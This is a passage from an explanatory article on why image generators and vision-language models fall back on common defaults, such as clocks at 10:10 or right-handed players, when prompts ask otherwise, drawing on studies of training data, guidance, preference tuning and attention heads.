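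The results also varied by subject, with the models giving the usual number for 73% of altered insects and other bugs but only 9% of altered houses. The number of chimneys varies from house to house, whereas beetles normally have six legs, so a model's prior should be weaker for houses. However, Alzahrani and colleagues did not measure how often these numbers occur in the training data, and chimneys may also be easier to see than insect legs.

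Models appear to give the usual answer once they recognise the subject in the picture. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised average accuracy by 4.3 points, much less than the gain from removing the background in the 2025 study. A model can still recognise the subject from those parts, since a feathered wing suggests a bird.

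Wang and colleagues instead changed the model's internal representation of the picture. As the model answered, they blocked the parts that stood for the usual answer, such as those that decoded to "peacock". This raised Gemma-4 31B's accuracy on a leg-counting task from 40.9% to 58.8%. Blocking the same number of other parts at random worked less well. The result is stronger evidence than the blurring because the picture itself stayed the same.

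### Solved examples before the question

In their main experiment, from October 2026, Wang and colleagues tested whether models already have the ability they seem to lack. Before each question, they showed a model up to 32 pictures with correct answers, a technique called in-context learning. This doesn't change the model's parameters, so a large improvement suggests that the model could already do most of the task.

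The five tasks were counting an animal's legs, naming an animal's colour, naming a road sign's shape, judging which way an object faces, and judging where an object stands relative to another. Some pictures showed the usual case and others an altered one, such as a diamond-shaped stop sign. The researchers balanced the possible answers as evenly as they could, so that a model could not gain just by learning which answer was most common.

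The table shows accuracy for five open models of similar size, with usual and altered pictures combined:

| Model | No examples | 16 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 31B | 75.2% | 86.6% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 69.9% | 79.6% |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 52.4% | 70.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 49.1% | 64.7% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 44.1% | 74.5% |

Wang and colleagues found that giving Qwen3-VL 235B, the largest model they tested, 16 examples raised its accuracy by 27.2 points on altered pictures but only 2.9 on usual ones. They argue that if the examples merely taught the answer format, accuracy should have risen about equally on both. But accuracy on the usual pictures was already near its maximum and could not have risen much, which weakens the argument.

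The examples may also have led the model to expect strange animals, since they included altered pictures wherever possible. There is a sign of this in the counting task, where Qwen3-VL 235B gained 29.4 points on altered animals but lost 6.3 on ordinary ones. A lower expectation of the usual number would contribute to both changes, but it could not produce the gain by itself, because a model that avoids "2" for a peacock still has to work out whether the answer is 1, 3 or 4.

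In many of these errors, then, the model had the ability to count correctly, but its prior kept it from doing so. The examples helped less with four- and five-legged animals, and they gave no reliable improvement when the model had to count between 8 and 16 plain shapes. With 10 or 15 shapes, accuracy was lower than without examples. The model therefore still has some difficulty counting larger numbers, even when the picture shows no familiar animal.

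### Left hands that models read as right

Models that process video also have trouble with left hands. In *SOMA*, Tashkovska, Ouerghemi and colleagues (2026) tested 37 models on clips from cameras worn during everyday activities. One group of questions asked which hand performed an action. The models averaged 78.8% when the correct answer was the right hand and 44.3% when it was the left. Five people who answered the same questions scored 89.8% for the right hand and 92.7% for the left, so the left-hand clips were no harder for them to judge.

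Tashkovska and colleagues attribute the gap to training data in which right-handed actions are more common, and suggest that models default to "right" when the visual evidence is weak. They did not count left and right hands in any training set, but some competing explanations fit less well. A model that confused left and right should do badly on both. The two meanings of "left" are also unlikely to explain the gap, because they usually agree in pictures from the wearer's own viewpoint.

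The gap is more convincing because of how the researchers chose their questions. They gave each question to four models without the video and discarded it if at least two answered correctly. This should have removed many right-hand questions that a model could get right by always guessing "right hand". The models still did much better on the right-hand questions that remained.

However, the 44.3% accuracy does not show how often the wrong answer was "right hand", because the questions had four options and some wrong answers to left-hand questions may have been something else. The prior could also come from text, where "right" is a very common word with several meanings.

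This result matters for the experiment on Gemini 3.1 Flash Image because Gemini 3.8 Flash judged which hand the people in the images were using. If the judge was biased towards answering "right", the experiment would overstate the right-handed default. SOMA did not test Gemini 3.8 Flash, but the older Gemini 3.5 Flash answered 73.1% of all SOMA's questions about hand use correctly, compared with 90.5% for people.

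### Do models misread clocks as 10:10?

A model can misread a clock for reasons other than frequency bias, such as confusing the two hands. As with drawn clocks, wrong answers are evidence of frequency bias only if they cluster at 10:10. An accuracy score does not show this, so researchers need to record the wrong times and use clocks set far enough from 10:10 that a small error cannot produce that answer.

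Cazzaniga's results are indirect evidence that two recent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, don't have a strong 10:10 bias when reading clocks. As his blind readers, they found many clocks at 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20 instead of seeing 10:10 everywhere.

A weaker bias could still affect how models read blurred or badly drawn dials, which give them less information. Cazzaniga also asked where the hands pointed instead of what time it was, which may have discouraged the models from answering from memory. To test for the weaker bias, one could draw dials with a script, so that the true times are certain, blur them by different amounts and ask models for the time. If the share of 10:10 readings grew with the blur while other wrong times stayed scattered, that would be frequency bias.

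## How does training on common examples produce a default?

If most clocks in the training pictures show 10:10, a model that imitates those pictures will mostly draw 10:10 when the prompt doesn't specify a time. Imitation is enough to explain this default, but not why the model would override a request for 2:35, since including "2:35" in the prompt can shift the output toward a different time. The result then depends on how much more likely 10:10 was than other times without the instruction, and how much "2:35" changes that.

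### The odds of 10:10 against 2:35

Bayes' rule, which McCoy and colleagues used to explain GPT-4's errors with ciphers, can also compare two possible outputs, A and B:

P(A | prompt) / P(B | prompt) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(prompt | A) / P(prompt | B)]

The first ratio on the right is the prior odds, meaning how much more common A is than B. The second is how much better the prompt fits A than B. In a collection of captioned pictures, this is how often the prompt's words appear in captions of A, divided by how often they appear in captions of B.

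In a hypothetical training set where 70% of clock photographs show 10:10 and 0.1% show 2:35, the prior odds are 700 to 1 in favor of 10:10. For a prompt of "2:35" to make 2:35 the likelier picture, the proportion of captions containing "2:35" must be more than 700 times as high for clocks at 2:35 as for clocks at 10:10.

A million such photographs would include 700,000 clocks at 10:10 and 1,000 at 2:35. Suppose that 1% of the captions for the clocks at 2:35 contain "2:35", which makes 10 captions. Suppose also that one in 10,000 captions for the clocks at 10:10 contains "2:35" for an unrelated reason, such as the time when a seller uploaded the picture, which adds 70 more. A caption is then a hundred times as likely to contain "2:35" if the clock shows that time, but 70 of the 80 captions that contain it still belong to clocks at 10:10. A model that had learned these examples perfectly would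 draw 10:10 seven times out of eight when asked for 2:35.

Without the 70 stray captions, the same model would draw 2:35 every time, even though only one photograph in a thousand shows it. Rarity alone therefore would not make a perfect learner override an instruction if captions always stated the time correctly.

Captions that omit the time would not mislead a perfect learner either, but they leave very few examples to learn from. A real model may need far more than ten pictures to learn how the digits relate to the hands, or it may have no good way to carry the difference between "2:35" and "2:40" from the prompt to the picture. In both cases the prompt hardly changes the odds, and most of the 700 to 1 imbalance remains.

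### What captions leave out

Caption writers tend to leave out whatever their readers can see or would not care about. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) calls this reporting bias and traces it to ordinary habits of conversation. Someone who photographs a cat and a dog will rarely write that the cat is to the left of the dog, because saying so would make the position sound important and raise the question of whose left is meant.

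They measured the habit in several collections of captioned pictures. For each of four kinds of wording, they searched for keywords such as "right of", then checked 100 matches by hand to estimate how many described something visible in the picture. The table compares LAION-2B, which pairs web pictures with the text that accompanied them, and COCO, a smaller collection with captions people wrote to describe the pictures.

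| Kind of wording | LAION-2B: keyword present | LAION-2B: describes the picture | COCO: keyword present | COCO: describes the picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.3% | 0.1% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Number | 8.8% | 1.7% | 10.8% | 10.4% |
| Absence ("no", "not") | 0.8% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Before or after an event | 0.9% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

By comparison, the word "black" alone appears in 3.2% of LAION's captions. The figures for wording that describes the picture are rough because each is based on only 100 examples.

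In LAION, about four out of five captions with a number word did not say how many things were in the picture. Like the stray captions in the clock example, they contained words for a feature that the picture did not show. Few captions show a model what the absence of something looks like, which may also help explain why ChatGPT kept drawing a bridge on Davis's violin "with no bridge".

A tenth of a percent of two billion captions is about two million, but that may not be enough examples for every feature. Kamath and colleagues argue that some features are easier to learn than others. Black looks much the same on shoes and on a horse, so every black object helps a model learn the color. Scenes "before a game" and "before an exam" look nothing alike, so a model may have to learn each separately.

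By this reasoning, clock times should be fairly easy to learn, because the hands at 2:35 form the same angles on every dial. The difficulty would be getting captions that state the time. This is an inference, because Kamath and colleagues did not count clock times or mentions of left-handedness. They also tested models that match or describe pictures, not image generators.

Caption writers describing COCO pictures mentioned number and position two to three times as often when they followed the instructions from two later datasets instead of the original ones. The pictures came from the same source, so the original captions lacked these details because of what the writers thought they were supposed to write.

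Captions also leave out entire objects. *A Survey of Current Datasets for Vision and Language Research* (2015) examined 500 photographs in which annotators had labelled everything visible, and reported that each caption named an average of 2.7 of the 8.04 main objects. If captions omit two thirds of the main objects, they probably omit details such as the position of a clock's hands even more often.

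Developers can replace web captions with text from a vision-language model, but this may introduce new errors. A captioning model that reports the usual number of legs, as the models tested by Vo and colleagues did, would describe a five-legged dog as having four. An image model trained on that caption would learn the wrong meaning of "four legs".

### Has anyone counted the clocks?

No one appears to have published a count of the clock times shown in an image model's training photographs. The 70% in the example above is made up, and the real share could be much higher or lower.

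To test a program that reads clocks, Yang, Xie and Zisserman (2021), in *It's About Time*, labelled by hand the time on clocks in 1,911 pictures from COCO and roughly 1,300 from OpenImages, another public collection. They report how often the program was right, but not how often each time occurred. Their labels could be used for a partial count. Because COCO consists mainly of everyday scenes, even a full tally of the labels would reveal little about watch advertisements, but it could show whether 10:10 is common outside advertising.

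Other researchers have inferred the shortage from the models' behaviour. Fu, González and colleagues (2025) write in *Have Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs) Really Learned to Tell the Time* that models that read pictures struggle with clocks "probably" because their training sets lack clocks showing different times. The link between the clocks that image models draw and their training photographs also remains an inference.

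### Common concepts and better results

In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) compared how often 4,029 concepts occurred in training data with how well 34 models handled them. Most of the concepts were objects, such as "goldfish", and the rest included actions and places. The researchers took the concepts from 27 test sets and counted them in five collections, which ranged from about 3 million to about 400 million captioned pictures.

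The researchers searched the captions for each concept and separately used a tagging model to find it in the pictures. Their main count included only pairs in which both the caption and the picture contained the concept. This matters because in 5% to 36% of pairs, depending on the collection, the caption and the picture had no concept in common.

Ten of the models were versions of CLIP, which scores how well a caption fits a picture. Their results improved roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the count:

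performance ≈ a + b × log(number of examples)

Suppose accuracy is 40% for concepts with 1,000 pictures and 50% for those with 10,000. Reaching 60% would then take 100,000, because each equal step in accuracy requires ten times as many pictures. More than two thirds of the concepts hardly occurred in the collections, so most concepts are at the low-accuracy end of this trend.

Udandarao and colleagues checked whether the line appeared only because test pictures of common objects resemble the training pictures more closely. They examined models trained on a set of 200 million pictures from which the 50 million most similar to the tests had been removed. Accuracy fell overall, but the line remained. It also appeared in models trained only on 30 million artificial pictures and captions with a different mix of concepts.

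The other 24 models were image generators, including several versions of Stable Diffusion. Their scores also rose with the logarithm of frequency, but the main result uses an automatic score for how attractive a picture looks. A handsome clock at 10:10 would get a high score even if the prompt asked for 2:35. The researchers found similar trends in CLIP scores and human ratings of how well the pictures matched their prompts. CLIP itself does worse on rare concepts, so the human ratings are better evidence.

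Udandarao and his co-authors then collected the 290 rarest concepts, such as the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. Forty versions of CLIP were up to 20 percentage points less accurate on these than on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, although the gap was narrower for larger models. Three image generators drew many of the rare concepts incorrectly, including an ocarina (a small wind instrument) and someone tossing a pizza.

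These results link frequency to performance but do not fully isolate frequency as the cause. A rare bird may also be hard to recognise because it looks like several other birds. Training the same model twice, with different numbers of pictures of one concept, would separate the two explanations.

Poor performance on something rare is not the same as an override either, since a bad picture of an ocarina may resemble nothing in particular. The counts also cover whole concepts, so clocks at 2:35 and 10:10 would both count as clocks. Applying the line to clock times or left-handed guitarists means assuming that features of an object behave like objects.

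The frequencies of concepts were also strongly correlated (0.63 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match), even between collections that different teams had gathered and filtered. This may help explain why so many companies' models share the same defaults. If clock times follow the same pattern, a developer who switches to another set of web pictures will get clocks showing much the same times.

Later work supports part of this account and qualifies another part. Kamath and colleagues found that larger models and more data were not enough for good results on position, number, absence or the order of events. They estimate that CLIP would need an impractically large model or amount of data to match people. But their point about colour limits what frequency can predict, because a model can often handle a rare combination if it has seen each part many times in other combinations. The number of pictures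 of that exact combination may therefore matter little.

### Clocks trained at every time of day

Training on a balanced set of clock pictures should remove the 10:10 default if a shortage of other times is the only cause. Güzelant and colleagues had such a set for their work on controlling clock hands. Its 10,406 realistic pictures were made from computer-drawn clocks whose exact times were known, and they covered 712 of the 720 minutes on a twelve-hour dial. The set averaged 14.5 pictures per minute of the dial but only about 6.1 around 10:10, which made 10:10 rarer than most other times.

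They used this set, with the times given in words, to train small additions to Stable Diffusion 2.1, an older model. The resulting model put both hands within 6 degrees of the requested time in 0.2% to 0.7% of pictures, depending on which of three automatic readers judged them. Choosing times at random would succeed in roughly 0.4%.

The same model did far better when the researchers gave it the time in another form. They converted the position of each hand into its sine and cosine, turned these into two artificial words and inserted them into the prompt. Accuracy rose to between 63% and 78%. The pictures therefore contained enough information to learn from, and Stable Diffusion could draw the hands, but it could not reliably translate the written time into hand positions.

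The format of the angles made a large difference. When Güzelant and colleagues supplied each angle as a plain number, accuracy stayed below 1%. Plain numbers jump at the top of the dial, where 359 degrees and 1 degree are almost the same direction but far apart as numbers, while sines and cosines change smoothly there. Accuracy also stayed below 1% when the researchers added the artificial words after the text encoder instead of before it.

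In a related test, researchers asked four older models to draw a certain fraction of a round object, such as a pizza. About 20% of the results were within a tenth of the requested fraction. By my calculation from the fractions used, always drawing half a pizza would score 21%. The fraction in the prompt had almost no correlation with the fraction in the picture. In the odds calculation, this means the prompt fitted every fraction about equally well, so the prior odds were unchanged.

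This is the best evidence that balanced data may not be enough, but it does not show that frequency is irrelevant. The extra training came after Stable Diffusion had learned from a much larger set of web pictures, and it left the text encoder unchanged. With words, the model also had to learn hundreds of separate times from about 14 pictures each, whereas with sines and cosines it could apply what it learned from one time to nearby times. This makes it hard to separate the effect of having too few examples from the effect of giving the model the time in a poor format.

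Written times are not always a poor route, though, since digits alone were enough for the two GPT 2.5 models in Cazzaniga's test.

### When raters prefer the familiar

A model that only reproduced its training data would show 10:10 about as often as the photographs do. Some models seem to show it more often. On Higgsfield, Nano Banana Pro set all 54 dials in 18 pictures to 10:10 when the prompt gave no time. If 70% of comparable photographs showed 10:10, a model that matched this share would show 10:10 in 18 pictures in a row about once in 600 attempts. The real share in product photographs may be close to 100%, which would be enough to explain the result. If it isn't, something after the initial training must strengthen the default, possibly guidance at generation time or preference tuning.

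In preference tuning, people compare or rate a model's responses, and developers train the model to produce the kind that people like. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that this makes language models repetitive because people tend to prefer familiar text. They call this preference typicality bias and relate it to findings in psychology, including that people like things more after seeing them often and are more convinced by text that is easy to read.

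*Verbalized Sampling* expresses the idea as a formula for the reward that a response *y* to a prompt *x* receives:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is how good the response really is, and π_ref is the probability the model assigned to it before tuning. The number α measures how much people favour typical responses. The last term is noise that depends only on the prompt, so it doesn't affect comparisons between two responses to the same prompt.

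Tuning raises the reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The strength of this penalty is β. The best possible result is to multiply each response's original probability by exp(r/β). When the reward includes the typicality term, that term becomes another power of the original probability, which gives:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y) / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

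If α is above zero, γ is above one and the distribution becomes sharper. For example, if α equals β, γ is 2, and a joke that was three times as likely as an equally good one before tuning would be nine times as likely afterwards. With a larger γ, the model would tell the same joke nearly every time.

Typicality bias can make an override either less or more likely to succeed, because π_ref is the probability after the model has taken the prompt into account, and the bias strengthens whichever output is already ahead at that point. In the clock example, the odds were still 7 to 1 for 10:10 after the words "2:35", and a γ of 2 would make them 49 to 1. If the words had turned the odds to 7 to 1 in favour of 2:35, the same sharpening would make 2:35 more likely.

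Raters should also reward a model for following the instruction. The formula implies that the requested output overtakes the common one only if its advantage in r_true exceeds (α + β) times the natural logarithm of the odds against it. Without typicality bias, the advantage would only have to exceed β times that logarithm. A rater who doesn't notice that the clock shows the wrong time gives the requested 2:35 no advantage.

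To test whether people prefer typical text, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people had rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of responses that answered the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings. People tended to give the higher helpfulness rating to the response that was more probable under an untuned language model. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one such model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

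This shows a preference for probable text, but calling it a bias assumes that the responses were equally good. Two correct answers can differ in clarity or organisation, and clear text may also be more probable, so part of α could reflect real quality. The estimates also use the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response, so they can't be inserted directly to calculate γ.

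Other work suggests that preference tuning is only one source of repetition. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which ordinary fine-tuning on example responses preserved variety, while a common form of preference tuning reduced it. It also cites Hamilton and Mimno, who traced a stock story about a man called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's later training data. This default also came from frequent examples, but in a much smaller set than the original web text.

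Later training does not always make a model repetitive either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that the outputs of models fine-tuned on example responses were sometimes less varied and sometimes more varied than the texts they were meant to match, depending on the model and the data.

Developers usually train a reward model to predict people's choices, and the reward model can add biases of its own. *One Bias After Another* (2026) suggests that reward models may give higher scores to responses in the style of the language models whose output is common in the reward models' training data. This bias would resemble typicality bias, even if the human raters had none.

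All of this evidence concerns text. The nearest result for pictures comes from Karim and colleagues, who found that people preferred watches set to 10:10 over those set to 8:20 or 11:30. If the people who rate generated pictures share that taste, preference tuning would push image models further towards 10:10. Comparing the clocks the same image model draws before and after such tuning would test this.

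## Why does the default win when the prompt says otherwise?

Training biases an image model strongly towards the common picture, and the prompt has to overcome that bias during generation. A prompt such as "a guitarist playing left-handed" can lose its effect in the text encoder, in the layers that connect words to parts of the picture, or in the first steps from noise to image. Language models are easier to examine, and researchers have found components in them that promote a memorised answer over the one in the prompt.

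### The text encoder

The text encoder splits the prompt into tokens and turns each one into a vector (a list of numbers). Its layers mix information between tokens, so the vector for "guitarist" can also carry information about "left-handed". The network that draws the picture receives only these vectors. If prompts for left-handed and right-handed guitarists produce nearly the same vectors, the network has no basis for drawing them differently.

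Stable Diffusion 2.1 and many other older models use the text encoder from CLIP, a model trained to pick out a picture's caption from many unrelated ones. Recognising words such as "guitarist" and "stage" is usually enough to find the right caption, so this training does little to make CLIP represent how the words relate.

*On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) summarises evidence that CLIP and similar models have trouble with word order, spatial relations, negation and counting. In a test called Winoground, the models must match two pictures to two captions that contain the same words in a different order, and they do only slightly better than chance.

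These tests involve both text and pictures, so the fault could be in either half of CLIP. Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models*, tested the text half alone. They trained other models to reconstruct captions from the single vector CLIP uses to summarise each one. These models did poorly on captions that involved relations between objects, counts, negation, or which property belonged to which object. They did significantly better with vectors from some other text encoders.

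*CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) instead finds that CLIP ignores structure when it compares text with pictures, but not when it processes either one alone. If so, CLIP's text vectors contain structural information that its matching scores don't reflect, and an image generator might learn to use it. Stable Diffusion also receives a vector for every token rather than a single summary vector, so tests of the summary vector may overstate how much information the generator loses.

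An encoder that recorded only which words were present could distinguish "left-handed" from "right-handed", but not "left hand on the strings, right hand on the neck" from "right hand on the strings, left hand on the neck", because those two descriptions contain the same words. Spelling out the pose can therefore make the request clearer to a person but not to the model.

Newer image models use larger language models as encoders. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux.1 combine CLIP with T5, a language model trained on text, while Qwen-Image and FLUX.2-dev use vision-language models. These encoders should represent word order and relations better, but Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux.1 still failed at clock times, and Qwen-Image and FLUX.2-dev did poorly on the impossible scenes in CF-World. The models differ in many other ways, so these results do not show how much the new encoders helped. Measuring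 that would require training the same image model with different encoders.

A good text encoder is also not enough. It may represent "2:35" accurately as a time, but the drawing network still has to learn from pictures which hand positions match that representation. In the clock experiment by Güzelant and colleagues, fine-tuning failed with written times but worked with hand positions expressed as sines and cosines, although both passed through the same unchanged text encoder. The encoder could therefore carry the hand positions when it received them in a suitable form.

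### Connecting words to parts of the picture

In the drawing network, attention sets how much each token affects each region of the picture. "Left-handed" has to affect both arms and the guitar together. If it changes only one of them, the picture is only partly mirrored.

Güzelant and colleagues found that giving each clock hand its own artificial word did not guarantee that the word would control that hand. They therefore restricted each word's attention to a box around its hand in 55% of training examples. They used a box around the whole clock in another 30% and no restriction in the remaining 15%, so that the finished model could work without boxes. The model still sometimes swapped the two hands' angles, so they added a second training phase that penalised such swaps.

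Information in the prompt can therefore affect the wrong part of the picture. The watches with the requested times in their date windows are another example.

### Why the pose settles early

As the noise falls during generation, large shapes become distinguishable before small ones. Suppose the image signal in each pixel is a tenth as strong as the noise. Averaging a block of 20 by 20 pixels leaves a uniform patch of colour unchanged but reduces independent noise by a factor of 20, which makes the signal twice as strong as the noise. A torso or the neck of a guitar can therefore take shape while the fingers are still indistinguishable from noise.

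The faint shapes that emerge then influence the later steps, because the model predicts the noise from both the prompt and the unfinished picture. Suppose the prompt alone makes a left-handed player four times as likely as a right-handed one, but the faint shapes fit a right-handed player a thousand times better. The combined odds are 250 to 1 in favor of a right-handed player. As the noise falls, the shapes become clearer and the prompt is even less likely to reverse the pose.

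Changing the pose late would also mean erasing the guitar's neck on one side and drawing it on the other. Almost nothing in the training data would resemble the pictures in between, with two necks or none. The later steps therefore mostly add strings, fingers and shadows to the existing pose.

An early decision does not in itself favour the default. If a perfect diffusion model had learned that 80% of pictures for a prompt should show left-handed players, about 80% of the starting noises would lead to a left-handed player. But an instruction about the pose has to take effect while the picture is still mostly noise. Yamamoto and colleagues could identify requested content early in the process, which fits this account.

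To find when a particular guitarist's pose becomes fixed, one could start with a prompt for a right-handed player and switch to one for a left-handed player after two, five or ten steps. If switching at a later step changed only details, the pose would already have been fixed.

### When guidance helps

Guidance should strengthen the prompt's effect at every step. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, train one network to predict noise both with and without a prompt, by leaving out the prompt at random during training. To generate a picture, they combine the two predictions:

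ε̃(z, c) = (1 + w) ε(z, c) − w ε(z)

Here *z* is the unfinished picture and *c* is the prompt. The first prediction on the right uses the prompt, and the second does not. The number *w* sets the strength of guidance. At zero, the model uses the prediction with the prompt, and higher values move the result further from what the model would draw without a prompt.

*Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) gives an equivalent formula with a guidance scale *s* = 1 + *w* and an empty caption for the prediction without a prompt. DALL-E 2, Imagen and the Stable Diffusion series adopted the method, according to *Generative Models* (2026).

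In an idealised form, guidance multiplies the probability of each picture by P(prompt | picture) to the power of *w*. Bayes' rule then gives the odds between two pictures, A and B:

guided odds = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(prompt | A) / P(prompt | B)]^(1 + w)

The exponent applies only to how well the prompt fits each picture, so it leaves the prior odds unchanged. Preference tuning with typicality bias, by contrast, sharpens both the prior and the prompt's effect.

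The table uses the earlier hypothetical clock collection, in which 10:10 is 700 times as common as 2:35. It shows how the odds after a request for 2:35 depend on how well the model has learned what the prompt means.

| How well the prompt fits 2:35, compared with 10:10 | No guidance (w = 0) | w = 1 | w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times as well | 7 to 1 for 10:10 | 14 to 1 for 2:35 | 143,000 to 1 for 2:35 |
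| Twice as well | 350 to 1 for 10:10 | 175 to 1 for 10:10 | 44 to 1 for 10:10 |
| Equally well | 700 to 1 for 10:10 | 700 to 1 for 10:10 | 700 to 1 for 10:10 |
| Half as well | 1,400 to 1 for 10:10 | 2,800 to 1 for 10:10 | 11,200 to 1 for 10:10 |

Even moderate guidance can reverse the odds if the model has learned the connection between "2:35" and the hands, but guidance cannot help if it has learned nothing about that connection. The last row could occur with a prompt such as "luxury watch advertisement, 2:35". A model that gets no usable information from the digits would still respond to "luxury watch advertisement", which fits pictures at 10:10 better than pictures at 2:35, so guidance would strengthen the default.

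Ho and Salimans use three overlapping groups of points, each standing for a class of pictures, to illustrate how guidance makes results more typical. As they increased guidance, each group moved away from the others and concentrated in a smaller area. They also generated pictures of malamutes, a breed of sled dog, with increasingly strong guidance, and report that guidance generally improves quality but reduces variety. A similar effect could favour pictures that are unmistakably of a guitarist, with the instrument in its usual position.

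Their experiments used classes such as "malamute" and did not test requests that contradict a default. The odds in the table are only approximate for real models, because the two noise predictions contain errors and their combination need not match any exact probability. One could test the prediction by keeping the prompt and starting noises the same, varying *w* and counting the left-handed guitarists.

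### Memorised facts and facts in the prompt

In language models, researchers can change a single component and see whether the answer changes. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, gave models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about Poland's capital. A model could answer "Warsaw", which it learned in training, or "London", which appears in the prompt. They paired 248 countries and territories with one another's capitals to make almost 63,000 prompts.

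In Pythia, a family of open models, the more often a country's name appeared in the training data, the more often the models gave its memorised capital, overriding the prompt. Larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters, relied more on memorised answers. These results link an override to measured frequency in the model's training data, which the clock studies cannot do.

Models were less likely to repeat the false capital if it was a common name, although a simple preference for common words would make "Beijing" more likely than "Palikir", the capital of Micronesia. Models may associate Beijing with China more strongly than Palikir with Micronesia, which would weaken the effect of the false statement about Poland.

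Pythia-1.4b has 384 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Yu and colleagues found one that strongly promoted the memorised capital. When they multiplied its output by −0.7, so that it worked against that answer, the share of answers taken from the prompt rose from 26% to 86.2%. Memorised answers fell from 43% to 4%, and the effect of frequency disappeared.

This head mainly promoted geographical words, and the same change did not work on a broader set of facts, so it was not a general switch between memory and prompt. Increasing memorised answers was also harder, and strengthening the head raised them only to 50%.

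Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, used prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small, a much older and smaller model than GPT-4, gave the redefined answer (here "Google" rather than "Apple") in 96% of 10,000 such cases. The researchers looked for the components that worked against the prompt.

Two attention heads focused on the word "Google" and lowered its score instead of raising the score of "Apple". Multiplying their attention to "Google" by five increased the share of answers based on the memorised fact from 4% to 50%. In Pythia-6.9B, the same change to three heads increased the share from 30% to 50%. A default can therefore win because the model suppresses the word in the prompt, even if it has processed that word correctly.

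The pattern may be less clear in newer models. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the main findings on GPT-2 and Pythia, but found that attention heads were much less specialised in Llama 3.1 8B. An override in that model may depend on several components, which would make it harder to correct by changing one or two of them.

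### Stored knowledge and pictures

Vision-language models show a similar competition. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested models on strange pictures paired with unfinished sentences, such as a wolf howling at the sun with "The wolf is howling at the". With the picture present, LLaVA-NeXT-7B favoured the usual ending, such as "moon", in 27% of cases.

The researchers then selected 20 heads that favoured the usual ending and 20 that favoured the picture. Strengthening the first group's attention to the text and weakening the second group's attention to the picture raised the share of usual endings to 74%. The opposite change reduced it to 16%. In Gemma3-12B, the share went from roughly 20% to as much as 83%. Changing 100 randomly chosen heads had little effect.

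In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026), Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues showed five models with 3 to 10 billion parameters a blue strawberry and asked what colour strawberries usually are. The models gave the usual colour only 17.7% to 55.7% of the time, and often answered with the colour in the picture. This is the opposite of frequency bias, because the common answer was correct and the picture overrode it.

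Removing 2.5% to 4.8% of the attention heads changed 68% to 96% of the answers based on stored knowledge, but only 0.8% to 7.5% of those based on the picture. Lietzow and colleagues conclude that these models follow the picture by default and need a small group of heads to answer from memory. However, they analysed only cases where the model had answered both kinds of question correctly, which excluded every case where a model reported the usual colour instead of the visible one.

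A model can also see that a strawberry is blue more easily than it can see that an animal has a fifth leg, and the weak visual evidence for the extra leg may not outweigh the model's prior for four.

*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examined counting errors on the altered pictures from Vo and colleagues, using small classifiers to try to read the count from the model's internal state at each layer. When a Qwen model gave the familiar number, the true count was clearly readable at a middle layer in 49.8% of cases for the 3-billion-parameter version and 62.5% for the 7-billion one. Later layers increasingly favoured the familiar count.

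That does not prove that the model used the true count and then discarded it. *Encoded but Disconnected* (2026) also found correct answers in the middle layers of three vision-language models that the models did not output. Inserting those internal states into another run did not reliably change the output, apart from an effect through one head in InternVL3, so a classifier can evidently read information that the model does not use.

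*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) reports a similar imbalance in nine models. Replacing the internal states at all token positions changed 60% to 84% of the outputs from the visible answer to the usual one, but never from the usual answer to the visible one. Replacing only the states at text positions changed at most 2%. It was thus much easier to remove the picture's influence than to make unused visual information affect the output.

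These experiments don't show that image generators have similar heads. Jeong and Lee found that in older Stable Diffusion models, many heads contributed to Neuschwanstein Castle's dominance over the coaster, so there may be no small group of heads to change.

### Prompt rewriting and reasoning in products

A commercial image tool may rewrite the prompt before running the image model, as ChatGPT did for DALL-E 3, or use a language model to plan the picture. The plan could specify that the minute hand should point at the 7 for 2:35. But Cazzaniga found that describing the hands' positions worked no better than giving the time in digits, so many image models would probably need more than a written plan.

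Cazzaniga was able to turn off prompt rewriting for Ideogram 4.5 on Higgsfield. The model still produced no fully correct image from text, so rewriting cannot explain that failure. The causes of other results are less clear. MAI Image 2.5 ignored every written time, which would also happen if a rewrite had removed the times from the prompt. The perfect results from the two GPT 2.5 models could come from a better image model, a planning step or both.

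## How can a test tell frequency from understanding?

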